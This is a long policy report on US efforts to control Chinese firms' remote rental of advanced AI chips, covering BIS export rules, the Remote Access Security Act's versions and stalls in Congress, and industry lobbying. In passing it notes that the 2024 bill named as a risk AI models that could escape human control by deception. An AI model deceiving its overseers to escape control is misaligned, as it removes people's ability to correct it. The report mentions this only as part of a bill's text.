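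The proposal would not have required a licence for rental. It was based on the president's emergency powers over malicious cyber activity, not on export control law. It was aimed at American providers, so it would not have covered Indosat's contract with INF Tech. It would, however, have given the government a record it lacked of who was renting American computing power and for what.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. An order from January 2021 was the basis for the identity checks, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI was the basis for the plan to report training runs. President Trump repealed the October 2023 order in January 2025, according to a timeline in Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). In July 2026, the law firm Freshfields set out the export rules and compliance risks for remote access in *Remote Access or Remote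 Possibility?* (2026) but mentioned no customer-identification duty of this kind.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was much more ambitious. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Such a system also affects rental, because an operator in a restricted country can rent out only the chips it can import. The rule would also have controlled the weights of certain closed AI models, the numbers that a tenant downloads at the end of a training run. For those models, the download would have been a transfer of a controlled item. Tan nevertheless calls the rule's cloud measures "limited steps".

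Industry and allied governments protested, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. The long delay caused confusion even about older controls. The Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies to another part of the regulations, and exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS did not publish guidance confirming that it did until 31 May 2026.

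On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) also issued a policy statement on training AI models, which it described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It named three activities that could require a licence:

- sending advanced AI chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo
- transferring chips already abroad for the same purpose
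- supporting such training as a US person

In each case, the person had to know that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud provider could still legally train a shopping assistant for Alibaba.

Some law firms nonetheless read the statement as a serious warning. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* pointed out that BIS had put providers on notice about Chinese customers, which might help it argue later that a provider "knew" about a military use. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. That threat may have been more useful to BIS than the licence requirement, since BIS could act on it without proving a violation. But it evidently didn't stop the trade. INF Tech's deal came to light six months later, and Freshfields still wrote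 in July 2026 that US rules generally didn't cover remote access.

BIS went a little further in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the agency reviewed applications to export certain chips. Applicants had to show that the recipient would screen remote users, and to list any remote users that were based in China, Russia or six other places or had parent companies there. The change affected only shipments that needed a licence, and a shipment to Indosat did not need one.

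### Could BIS have acted without Congress?

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican who introduced the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access to the chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes him in full. If he was right, only Congress could close the gap. The law firm Akin took much the same view in *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), writing that US law let the government regulate exports of the chips but not remote access to them.

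Export Law Blog gives the fullest argument for this position. ECRA lists what BIS may control, remote access isn't on the list, and the same limits appeared in the older statutes that BIS was interpreting in 2009. On this view there was no loophole, because Congress passed ECRA nine years after the first cloud opinion and kept the existing terms. This is a strong argument against calling the rental itself an export, but it isn't conclusive because the definition uses the word "includes".

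CSET thought that BIS "arguably" could restrict rental through its power over US persons. Congress had expanded that power in December 2022 to cover support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", and BIS had not yet used the addition when CSET wrote in 2023. The power would be a sound basis for stopping an American company from renting chips to the Chinese police, but a poor one for banning rental to all Chinese customers. The U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* ties it to specific activities, such as missiles and chemical weapons, and training a commercial chatbot is not among them. CSET also pointed out that a foreign operator could avoid the restriction by keeping Americans off its China sales team, and that a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American company doesn't count as a US person.

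Tan describes a more promising route, which is to control the export of the chip itself. Sending a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export, so BIS can require a licence and make it conditional on who will use the chip remotely. The access restrictions in the 2009 opinion worked in a similar way, as did the January 2026 policy, and BIS eventually based its November 2026 rule on exports and transfers of chips too. The main limit is that chips sold to a data centre in the United States, for example in Virginia, need no export licence to which BIS could attach a condition. Tan therefore says the agency has limited tools there.

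Chips that had already reached a foreign data centre are the hardest case. An in-country transfer requires only a new end use or end user, so the chips don't have to move. BIS could say that a Chinese tenant who takes over 2,300 chips for several years is their new end user, and the May 2025 statement leaned toward this reading for military uses. But the same reading would make signing up any new cloud customer a transfer, which is hard to reconcile with 16 years of treating the cloud as a service. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's later claims about such deployments "contestable".

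The government sometimes acted before the law was clear. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary told the American AI developer Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the military-intelligence rules. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, found it unclear whether the letter covered people who only used the models online. Anthropic shut off access anyway. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to test the limits of BIS's authority.

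Much of the disagreement comes from treating rental as a single legal problem. BIS probably needed a new statute to license remote access itself, and without one it had little authority over chips in American data centres. But it could already put conditions on chip exports to South-East Asia, where the best-documented rentals took place. Under both Biden and Trump, it left most of that power unused until November 2026, so the failure of the bills cannot fully explain why those rentals stayed legal.

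## The bills and how each attempt ended

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, has led most of the attempts in Congress to bring chip rental under export controls. He introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2024 as H.R. 8152 and again in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. He also drafted it as an amendment to the yearly defence bill three years in a row. In December 2025 Senator Dave McCormick introduced a narrower version, S. 3519. The House has passed Lawler's bill twice, but no version appears to have reached a vote in the Senate.

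### What the House bill would do

The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the US House passed in January 2026 would amend ten sections of ECRA, the export control statute. Most of the changes add "remote access" alongside "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer", so that BIS could use the same powers over rentals as over shipments.

The bill's reach depends mainly on its new definition of remote access. The term covers a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction from a different location through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to American security or foreign policy. INF Tech's rental in Indonesia would count as remote access only after the Secretary made that finding, but it would meet the other conditions because the Shanghai company used chips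 under US jurisdiction abroad over the internet.

The bill sets no deadline or standard of evidence for a finding, and it leaves open whether a finding should concern one customer, one type of chip or a whole country. The Secretary could therefore cover every Chinese company that rents chips above a certain level of performance, decide case by case, or never make a finding.

The definition requires that the access happen on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". These are the four levels of fault in American criminal law, and together they cover nearly everything except a blameless accident. The phrase is hard to interpret because it describes the customer's access, while a cloud provider will mainly want to know how careful it has to be itself. Another sentence leaves the standard of proof for criminal cases unchanged, so a provider wouldn't go to prison for negligence. BIS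 can already impose civil penalties under ECRA without proving fault.

After a finding, Commerce could require a licence for the access, attach conditions to it, or refuse it. It could restrict rental by companies on the Entity List, which can otherwise rent chips they are not allowed to buy. It could also tell a company that a particular customer needs a licence, without first writing a general rule.

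ECRA's penalties would apply to both the customer and the access provider. The maximum for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $2.4 billion for a rental the size of Tencent's $1.2 billion contract. Commerce could also bar a violator from using or providing remote access. American prosecutors can't easily reach operators in Indonesia or Malaysia, who would probably worry more about losing their supply of American chips than about any of these penalties.

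Finally, the Secretary would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee "fully and currently informed" about any planned rules. The Secretary would tell them what risk a rule addresses, how it addresses that risk and how it might affect the American economy, in a classified setting if necessary. The bill expressly says that the rules would not require the committees' approval.

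The bill therefore gives the Commerce Department a power but bans nothing by itself. Signing it into law would not change whether a Blackwell chip could legally be rented to a company in Shanghai. Supporters have often described the bill as stronger than that. Lawler told the House in 2024 that once his bill became law, all exports of chips, including through the cloud, "will be prohibited". *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, lists the steps needed to close the gap, including a prohibition on access and a requirement that cloud providers check who their customers are. The House bill contains neither, so Commerce would have to write both into regulations.

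The bill would allow an administration to leave chip rental unrestricted, although Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, claimed in the 2026 debate that it "demands that the administration act". The wording offers a little support for his claim, because under the part of ECRA that the bill amends, the president "shall control" exports. But that instruction has been in the law since 2018, and most American exports still need no licence.

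### How the texts differ

Lawler's bill changed a good deal between its two passages through the House, and McCormick's differs from both.

| | H.R. 8152 (passed the House, September 2024) | H.R. 2683 (passed the House, January 2026) | S. 3519 (introduced in the Senate, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Those on the Commerce Control List | Any item under ECRA's jurisdiction | Those on the Commerce Control List |
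| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Connection | Any network | Any network | Cloud infrastructure services, from outside the United States |
| Risk test | Use "may pose a serious risk" | Secretary finds that use "could pose a serious risk" | Secretary finds that use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
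| Examples of risky use | Training dangerous AI models, using certain quantum computers, using hacking tools | None | Training dangerous AI models, offensive hacking, surveillance that undermines human rights |
| Expiry | None | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of sensitive items. It includes advanced AI chips, so dropping the list in 2026 made little difference to chip rental, though the change would also let a Secretary regulate less sensitive hardware.

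The loss of the examples matters more. The 2024 text, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), listed three kinds of dangerous AI model: those that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, those that could find and exploit software flaws automatically, and those that could escape human control by deception. The words "such as" introduced the list, so it wasn't exhaustive, but a company accused of a violation could still have argued that an online shopping assistant looked nothing like any of them. Under the 2024 text, the president would choose the items, but the definition didn't specify who would judge whether a use was risky. The 2026 text gives that job to the Secretary, which is clearer for cloud providers and leaves their customers with less to argue about.

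Lawler's first drafts were broader than anything the House passed, and in both Congresses the text got narrower before it reached the floor. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), H.R. 2683, covered any foreign person's access over a network to any item under US jurisdiction, plus "any other form of access" that the Secretary might add by regulation. It had no risk test, so a Canadian logging on to an American-made server would have counted as remote access, though this would have stayed legal unless BIS required a licence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said in 2024 that the drafters had used comments from the Biden administration, received after the committee's vote, to "appropriately scope the bill".

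McCormick's bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is narrower still. It covers only what the government's standards agency calls "Infrastructure as a Service", in which a customer rents processors, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. INF Tech's rental fits that description, but the Azure OpenAI services that the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute sought do not, because the institute would have received answers from a finished model. The House bill is less clear on such services, because someone who types a question into a chatbot is, in a loose sense, using a chip over a network, and a determined Secretary might try to require a license for that too.

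The words "has demonstrated" are ambiguous, which could limit Commerce's power. They may require that a particular customer's use has already shown a serious risk. In that case Commerce could rarely act before the damage was done, and it would be hard to restrict INF Tech, which said it was working on finance and health. The power would be much more useful if a general kind of use only had to have shown a risk somewhere. The bill's examples don't settle which reading is correct. They describe models that actually do dangerous things, whereas the 2024 text described models that "could" do them.

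S. 3519 also includes more provisions about the cloud industry. Commerce would have to tell Congress how a rule might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. Within a year, it would also have to hold a public roundtable with industry and then publish a report on matters such as customers' privacy, compliance costs and the speed of licensing.

### Whose access the House bill covers

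Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor of H.R. 2683, told the House in January 2026 that the bill defines remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern". He said the term meant those from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

That is wrong. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), printed in the Congressional Record two pages before his speech, uses the words "a foreign person" and lists no countries. Under ECRA, that term covers a German bank or an Indonesian telecom company as well as a Shanghai start-up.

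Baumgartner was almost certainly describing the Senate bill. His explanation matches, in places word for word, a 2025 press release about S. 3519 from Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*. Both list the same countries, use the same example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of chips overseas, and give the same three examples of dangerous use. None of these appears in H.R. 2683. The confusion continued in June 2026, when FDD Action endorsed both bills together and named the four countries without mentioning that only the Senate text is limited to them.

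Commerce could write a rule that applied only to the four countries, and it would have good political reasons to. But the difference between the two texts could matter in the Gulf. Amo complained in the same debate that President Trump had loosened controls on chip sales to data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The House text would let a later administration require licences for remote use by Saudi or Emirati companies, while the Senate text would allow this only if the company had a Chinese parent or some other link to the four countries.

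The House wording is also narrower because ECRA doesn't treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, whoever owns it. Under H.R. 2683, RiCloud AI, the San Jose company with a parent in Shenzhen, could therefore use rented chips without engaging in remote access. S. 3519 takes the parent company into account, but it applies only to access from outside the United States, so it wouldn't cover RiCloud's staff in California either.

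### 2024: a voice vote and a committee that didn't act

Lawler introduced H.R. 8152 on 29 April 2024, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 16 May, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*. He also tried to amend the defence bill. His draft amendment, dated 30 May, has the broad definition with no risk test (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36*, 2024). A week later, Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* (2024) mentioned a proposal of this kind among dozens of others on exports, sanctions and foreign investment.

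The amendment never became law, but it isn't clear which step stopped it. The Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House can debate, may have kept it off the floor in June, or negotiators from the two chambers may have left the idea out of the final defence bill in December.

The House considered H.R. 8152 on 9 September 2024 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Lawler and Meeks spoke for it and nobody spoke against it. The bill passed by voice vote, and no member asked for a recorded vote. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as passing in a larger package of legislation on China. It was one of a group of China bills, but the House voted on it separately.

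A voice vote on an uncontested bill shows that nobody chose to oppose it publicly that day, but not how many members would have voted for it in a roll call.

The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* records the bill's last action there. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the committee, could have scheduled a vote, and Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, could have tried to take the bill straight to the floor, but neither did. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, less than four months after reaching the Senate and with an election in between.

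### 2025: a unanimous committee and a long wait

The second attempt began on 7 April 2025, when Lawler introduced H.R. 2683 with Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, as his main partner. Two days later the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 51 votes to 0, according to the legislative database Open States.

The bill then waited nine months for a vote by the full House. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, decide when the House votes. They could probably have passed the bill in the spring, since its unanimous support in committee made it an obvious candidate for the fast procedure. A government shutdown explains part of the delay, because it kept the House from voting between 19 September and 12 November 2025. The leaders gave no public reason for the more than five months of delay before the shutdown.

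In the meantime Lawler went back to the defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 2 September 2025, contains his bill with the risk test and the duty to inform Congress, in the wording the House passed in January 2026.

To get a vote, he needed the House Rules Committee to list the amendment. The committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 3838)* (2025) came out on 9 September and barred every amendment that wasn't listed. Republicans held nine of the committee's 13 seats and the Speaker chooses its Republican members, so in practice the majority's leaders decided what the House could debate.

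Competition was severe because members had submitted more than 1,100 amendments, on subjects from nuclear reactors to creatine in soldiers' rations. Democrats on the committee forced 15 recorded votes on matters they wanted the House to take up, and won one, on repealing old authorisations for war in Iraq. None of the 15 concerned remote access, so if the committee left Lawler's amendment out, no member of either party forced a recorded vote on it.

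The committee probably left out Lawler's amendment. He filed it on September 2, 2025, and the committee had screened it by September 9, which fits AP's placing of the latest failure in that month. This is an inference from the dates, and the committee doesn't publish its reasons for omitting amendments.

Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted American chip makers to offer advanced AI chips to American firms before selling them to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). His amendment came two days after Lawler's and concerned the same chips, but it would not have addressed renting them.

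### Which four attempts did AP count?

The Associated Press counted four attempts since September 2024 without listing them. The following table is a reconstruction from congressional documents.

| Candidate | Where it stood or stopped | Who could have moved it | Fit with AP's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8152 | Lapsed in the Senate Banking Committee | Brown as chair; Schumer as majority leader | Good. The House passed it in September 2024 |
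| Amendment to the fiscal 2025 NDAA | Unclear | The House Rules Committee; later, negotiators from both chambers | Doubtful. Lawler drafted it in May 2024 |
| H.R. 2683 | Waiting for a House vote in October 2025 | Johnson and Scalise | Good on the dates, but the bill had not failed |
| Amendment to the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Probably the House Rules Committee | The committee's Republican majority and the Speaker | Good. It matches AP's "last month" |

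Three of these fall within AP's period. The fiscal 2025 amendment is the most likely fourth, but only on a generous reading, because Lawler wrote it more than three months before that period began. It would fit better if supporters had also pressed for the measure in the final defence negotiations that autumn. Such talks produce few public documents, but a lobbyist or congressional aide could have told the reporters about them. AP may equally have counted something else.

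"Failed" is misleading for most of these attempts, and it would be more accurate to write that none had become law. Nobody is on record voting against remote access controls in any of them. When members voted, they approved the bill, once by voice vote and once by 51 to 0. H.R. 8152 lapsed because a committee didn't take it up, and the September amendment seems to have stopped at a committee that didn't list it. H.R. 2683 was still pending when AP published, and it passed the House less than 11 weeks later.

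This also narrows the question of who was responsible. A handful of people controlled the schedules, and any one of them could block a bill by not acting, so a bill could fail without a majority of Congress turning against the idea.

### The Senate bill and the second House vote

McCormick introduced S. 3519 on 17 December 2025, seven weeks after the AP story. His main partner was Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who had told AP about the technology companies' "big wallet". Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, joined them. Wyden argued that foreign countries shouldn't be able to get around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet".

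The House took up H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026. The rules set aside 40 minutes for debate. Amo, the Democrat who controlled half of that time, would have led the opposition if the bill had been contested. He supported the bill, and nobody used the time to oppose it.

Republicans mostly argued for consistency. Bill Huizenga of Michigan, who had held a subcommittee hearing on export control loopholes in November, said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". He also liked that the bill gave "all administrations" authority and flexibility, and it does leave every decision to the Secretary. Lawler was more careful than in 2024, telling the House that his bill gave Commerce "the authority to regulate" controlled items through the cloud.

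Amo accepted the argument about consistency and added one about Trump. He said the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had included some limits on remote access, and that Trump had "rescinded" the rule without replacing it. At that point, the administration had only announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Amo saw passing the bill as a way to tell Trump to do more to protect American technology, so the two parties were voting for the same text with different hopes. But the bill leaves the decision to the administration, which makes it an odd remedy if the administration's unwillingness was the problem, as Amo suggested.

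Lawler asked for a recorded vote this time, and the House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two thirds of those voting would have been 261. None of the 22 opponents objected during the debate, so their reasons aren't in its record.

The margin shows that House support was broad and that members were willing to go on record, which the 2024 voice vote had left unclear. This makes the earlier nine-month wait look more like a result of the leadership's priorities than a shortage of votes, though opinion could have shifted between the spring and January.

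### Back in the Senate Banking Committee

The Senate received H.R. 2683 on 13 January 2026 and referred it to the Banking Committee, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act*. The committee already had S. 3519. Tim Scott of South Carolina now chaired it, because Republicans had taken control of the Senate since 2024. McCormick, who supported the measure, was also a member.

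Even so, both bills stayed in committee. PolicySoup's *S. 3519 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the Senate bill there in June 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* listed the House bill there in August. There is no sign of a committee vote since then. The proposal has stalled in the same committee under a Democratic chair and a Republican one, which counts against any explanation based on one party or one senator.

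Differences between the House and Senate texts could be part of the problem. If the Senate passed McCormick's version, the House would have to either accept its list of four countries, tougher risk test and expiry date, or negotiate. Those differences are real but not unusual, and four senators from both parties had already agreed on one text.

Lawler tried again to use the defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 17 June 2026, would have added H.R. 2683 to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, with the same definition and the same duty to inform Congress. It is unclear whether the committee allowed a vote on it.

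A dispute unrelated to chips delayed the defence bill over the summer. Johnson tried to tie the bill to an elections bill, the SAVE Act, and the House rejected the rule for debating the two. According to NOTUS's *Johnson's Defense Bill Gamble Collapses*, this held up votes on more than 300 amendments that the House Rules Committee had cleared. The committee wrote another rule, and the House eventually passed the bill. ASA, a trade association, expected in its update *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the Senate would take up its own version in the autumn and that the two chambers would vote on a compromise only after the November elections.

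Some supporters of Lawler's bill, which would let the government stop these customers, have also backed a bill to identify them. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China and an original cosponsor of H.R. 2683, announced the new bill in June 2026 with the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer. It would make cloud providers verify their users' identities and give the providers legal protection for reporting misuse to the government. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) argues that companies now face "extraordinary legal risks" if they hand over customers' records, which was one of the industry's own complaints about the identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024.

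By early December 2026, BIS had restricted much of the rental trade without either Lawler's bill or McCormick's. Each bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless lawmakers pass it or put its text in the final defence bill.

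## The lobbying and whether it stopped the bills

The committee chairs and party leaders never had to explain on the record why they did not advance the Remote Access Security Act, so the evidence about their reasons is mostly indirect. AP looked for it in the lobbying reports that the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires and Congress publishes online.

### What lobbyists have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying expenses pass a low threshold, and so must a firm that lobbies for clients. Both must then file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The Act counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for the client on lobbying. Chief executives who visit a few senators usually don't meet that test, so the reports don't name them,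 even if their visits matter most.

Each report names the client, the individual lobbyists, the issues, with bill numbers where practical, and the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted. It gives a single dollar total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers don't have to state whether the client supports or opposes a bill, which members of Congress its lobbyists met, or how much money went to each bill. They report campaign donations separately, twice a year. Written comments on a proposed rule, such as the ones SIIA and BSA sent to BIS about cloud computing, don't count as lobbying contacts.

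There is no sign of influence through appointments either. The Associated Press reported that Eric Hirschhorn, whom President Obama put in charge of export controls, had represented a trade group that lobbied for technology exporters. BIS issued two of its three cloud opinions during his tenure, but his background can't explain the first, which set the policy in 2009, before he took office.

### One report, line by line

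Nvidia (2026) filed a report on 20 April 2026 that names both the House and Senate versions of the rental bill. The report covers January to March, the quarter in which the House passed H.R. 2683.

| Entry | What Nvidia reported |
|---|---|
| Registrant and client | Nvidia Corporation for both |
| Expenses | $1,290,000 |
| Accounting method | C (a definition from tax law) |
| General issue area | Trade, the first of five areas |
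| Specific issues | The Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683 and S. 3519), the fiscal 2027 NDAA, how Commerce carries out ECRA, and amendments to the EAR |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, Commerce, Treasury, National Economic Council, National Security Council, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Lobbyists | Ned Finkle, Stewart Barber, Zachary Isakowitz, Flynn Rico-Johnson, David Shahoulian |
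| Interest of foreign entities | Blank |

Nvidia is both registrant and client because the five lobbyists are its own staff. Such a company must also include payments to outside lobbying firms in its total, and those firms report the same money as income, so adding all the reports together would count it twice. Method C makes the total harder to interpret because the tax definition of lobbying also covers lobbying state governments and appealing to the public.

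The $1.29 million covers trade and four other areas: energy, labour and competition, the computer industry, and defence. Nvidia says it lobbied on no specific legislation in those four. Splitting the total evenly across the five areas, and then trade's share across its six items, would assign $43,000 to the rental bill, but the real figure could be anywhere from a few hundred dollars to most of the total.

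The list of bodies contacted also applies to the whole trade section, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia talked to the Treasury about chip rental or something else. Nor does the report show whether Nvidia supported or opposed the bill, though support is unlikely.

The entries also list past government jobs for four of the five lobbyists. Isakowitz was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, until October 2023. McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee when it approved Lawler's first bill in May 2024. The approval was by unanimous consent, according to *H.R. 8152*, a page from Quiver Quantitative, a company that tracks politicians and lobbying. NOTUS describes McCaul as an advocate of strong controls on AI chips. Having his former aide on staff is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia could stop a bill in his committee.

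Companies do pay for such connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue once the senator left office. The study measures what clients will pay for access and provides much less evidence of what they get for it.

Nvidia's previous report, for the last quarter of 2025, disclosed $1.46 million in lobbying spending. As quoted by Quiver Quantitative, its trade section lists the Chip Security Act and the fiscal 2026 defence bill but not the rental bill, the Remote Access Security Act. So Nvidia added the rental bill to that section only after all four of the failures AP describes. It could have lobbied against rental controls earlier under the defence bill, but the amendment the report specifies is a different one, about chip sales.

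### AP's two numbers

AP's figure of more than 100 lobbyists may reflect a large campaign, but a few companies could account for it. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists 13 people in its computer industry section alone, and eight teams that size would total 104 people. Every lobbyist listed in a section counts equally, whether they spent the quarter on the bill or mentioned it once.

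Lobbyists are also easy to overcount. Nvidia's five lobbyists appear in all five sections of its report, so a count that didn't remove duplicates would find 25. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Synopsis*, a database built from the filings, warns that a lobbyist whose name is spelled two ways may appear twice, and that people listed for a client may no longer work on its business. AP's reporters may well have dealt with these problems, but they didn't publish their list or method.

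The total depends mostly on which reports a search includes. Quiver Quantitative's page for H.R. 8152 shows no companies lobbying on it. AP probably reached its number by searching more widely, since companies often describe their work without naming a bill. Oracle's *Lobbying Report* (2024), for the quarter in which Lawler introduced H.R. 8152, lists US–China trade relations, data centres and the defence bill, but not Lawler's bill. Microsoft's report lists cloud computing policy, US–China trade, the defence bill and funding for a high-speed railway in the Pacific Northwest. Counting such reports will include people who never discussed chip rental, but excluding them will miss some who did.

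The figure is still good evidence that the industry noticed the proposals and had people ready to talk about them, but it can't show how hard those people worked or what they asked for.

AP's second number, hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades, includes all the spending in reports from lobbyists who listed key China trade bills "among other issues". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reported a single total of $13.93 million for the second quarter of 2024, covering work on everything from aerospace to bankruptcy, including a bill about air passengers with disabilities. If listing one China trade bill is enough for a report to be counted, the whole $13.93 million would be included, and a filer of that size would add more than $100 million in two years. AP may have left the Chamber out, since it represents business in general, but large technology associations raise the same problem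 on a smaller scale.

Most of those two decades also came before the first rental bill, which dates from April 2024. The total is therefore a very high upper limit on what the industry spent on a much wider set of China trade bills. But it shows that these companies could afford to keep lobbyists in Washington year after year, which matters if stopping a bill takes persistence more than a single burst of effort.

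### Who opposed the bill and who supported it

The clearest statement of industry opposition is a letter from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025), a trade association with 80 member companies. Its president, Jason Oxman, sent the letter to the leaders of both parties in both chambers of Congress on 8 September 2025 and copied the committees that handle export controls and defence. He wrote that the Remote Access Security Act could harm the competitiveness of American companies and that, "at a minimum", any version needed more work so that companies could comply with it in areas such as computing power, quantum science and malicious hacking.

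The letter expressed opposition but left room to negotiate. Oxman said an amendment from Senators McCormick and Wyden made "some improvements" and asked for more precise limits. He was much more critical of the GAIN AI Act, the plan Wicker backed to put American chip buyers first, calling it "overly broad". He added that the letter gave the members' collective view, not any one company's, so it can't be used to attribute a position to Nvidia or Microsoft.

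The letter also helps account for AP's unexplained count of four attempts. The missing fourth is probably the McCormick–Wyden amendment, a version of the rental bill that the two senators introduced to the Senate's fiscal 2026 defence bill more than three months before they introduced S. 3519. It fits AP's dates far better than Lawler's amendment of May 2024, and AP also interviewed Wyden. Oxman describes the GAIN AI Act as part of the managers' package, the amendments that the senators in charge of a bill agree to take together, but describes the rental amendment only as introduced.

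Individual companies have said less. Besides Nvidia's report, Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* reproduces a lobbying report that lists H.R. 2683 next to the GAIN AI Act but gives no position. The client is probably Oracle, because a long sentence about IT procurement and cybersecurity standards also appears word for word in Oracle's 2024 report. Lobbyists for other clients named H.R. 2683 in 2025, typically next to digital trade or relations with China, without giving a position.

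Tech companies were not all on the same side. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia was fighting. Both companies run large clouds and would have had priority for chips under the bill. Their interests in chip rental are different, because they sell it.

The bill's supporters lobbied too. In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, sent its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) to Majority Leader John Thune, Schumer, and the two senior members of the Banking Committee, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. The letter urged them to "prioritize passage", which suggests that supporters thought the bill would pass if it got a vote. FDD Action endorsed both versions in June. IAPS backed the new authority but thought the Senate bill's definition of cloud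 services was too narrow, so supporters as well as opponents criticised the text.

### Teter, the chip association and the 2026 spending figures

On 1 December 2026, the CBS News investigation *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

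According to CBS, the effort urged lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. The headline refers to chip sales, and Josh Boswell's video report, *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*, describes the aim as preventing restrictions on AI chip sales. The finding therefore concerns sales rather than rental, although "technology" could include cloud services. Sales and rental overlap commercially because operators such as Indosat buy Nvidia's chips to serve Chinese tenants. The same people could easily have raised both with the same officials, but CBS doesn't report that they did.

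Its account is still useful because it describes influence that the disclosure reports can miss. Teter isn't one of the five lobbyists on Nvidia's report for early 2026, so if he was in contact with the Commerce Department that often, a count of registered lobbyists would leave out one of the company's most important advocates.

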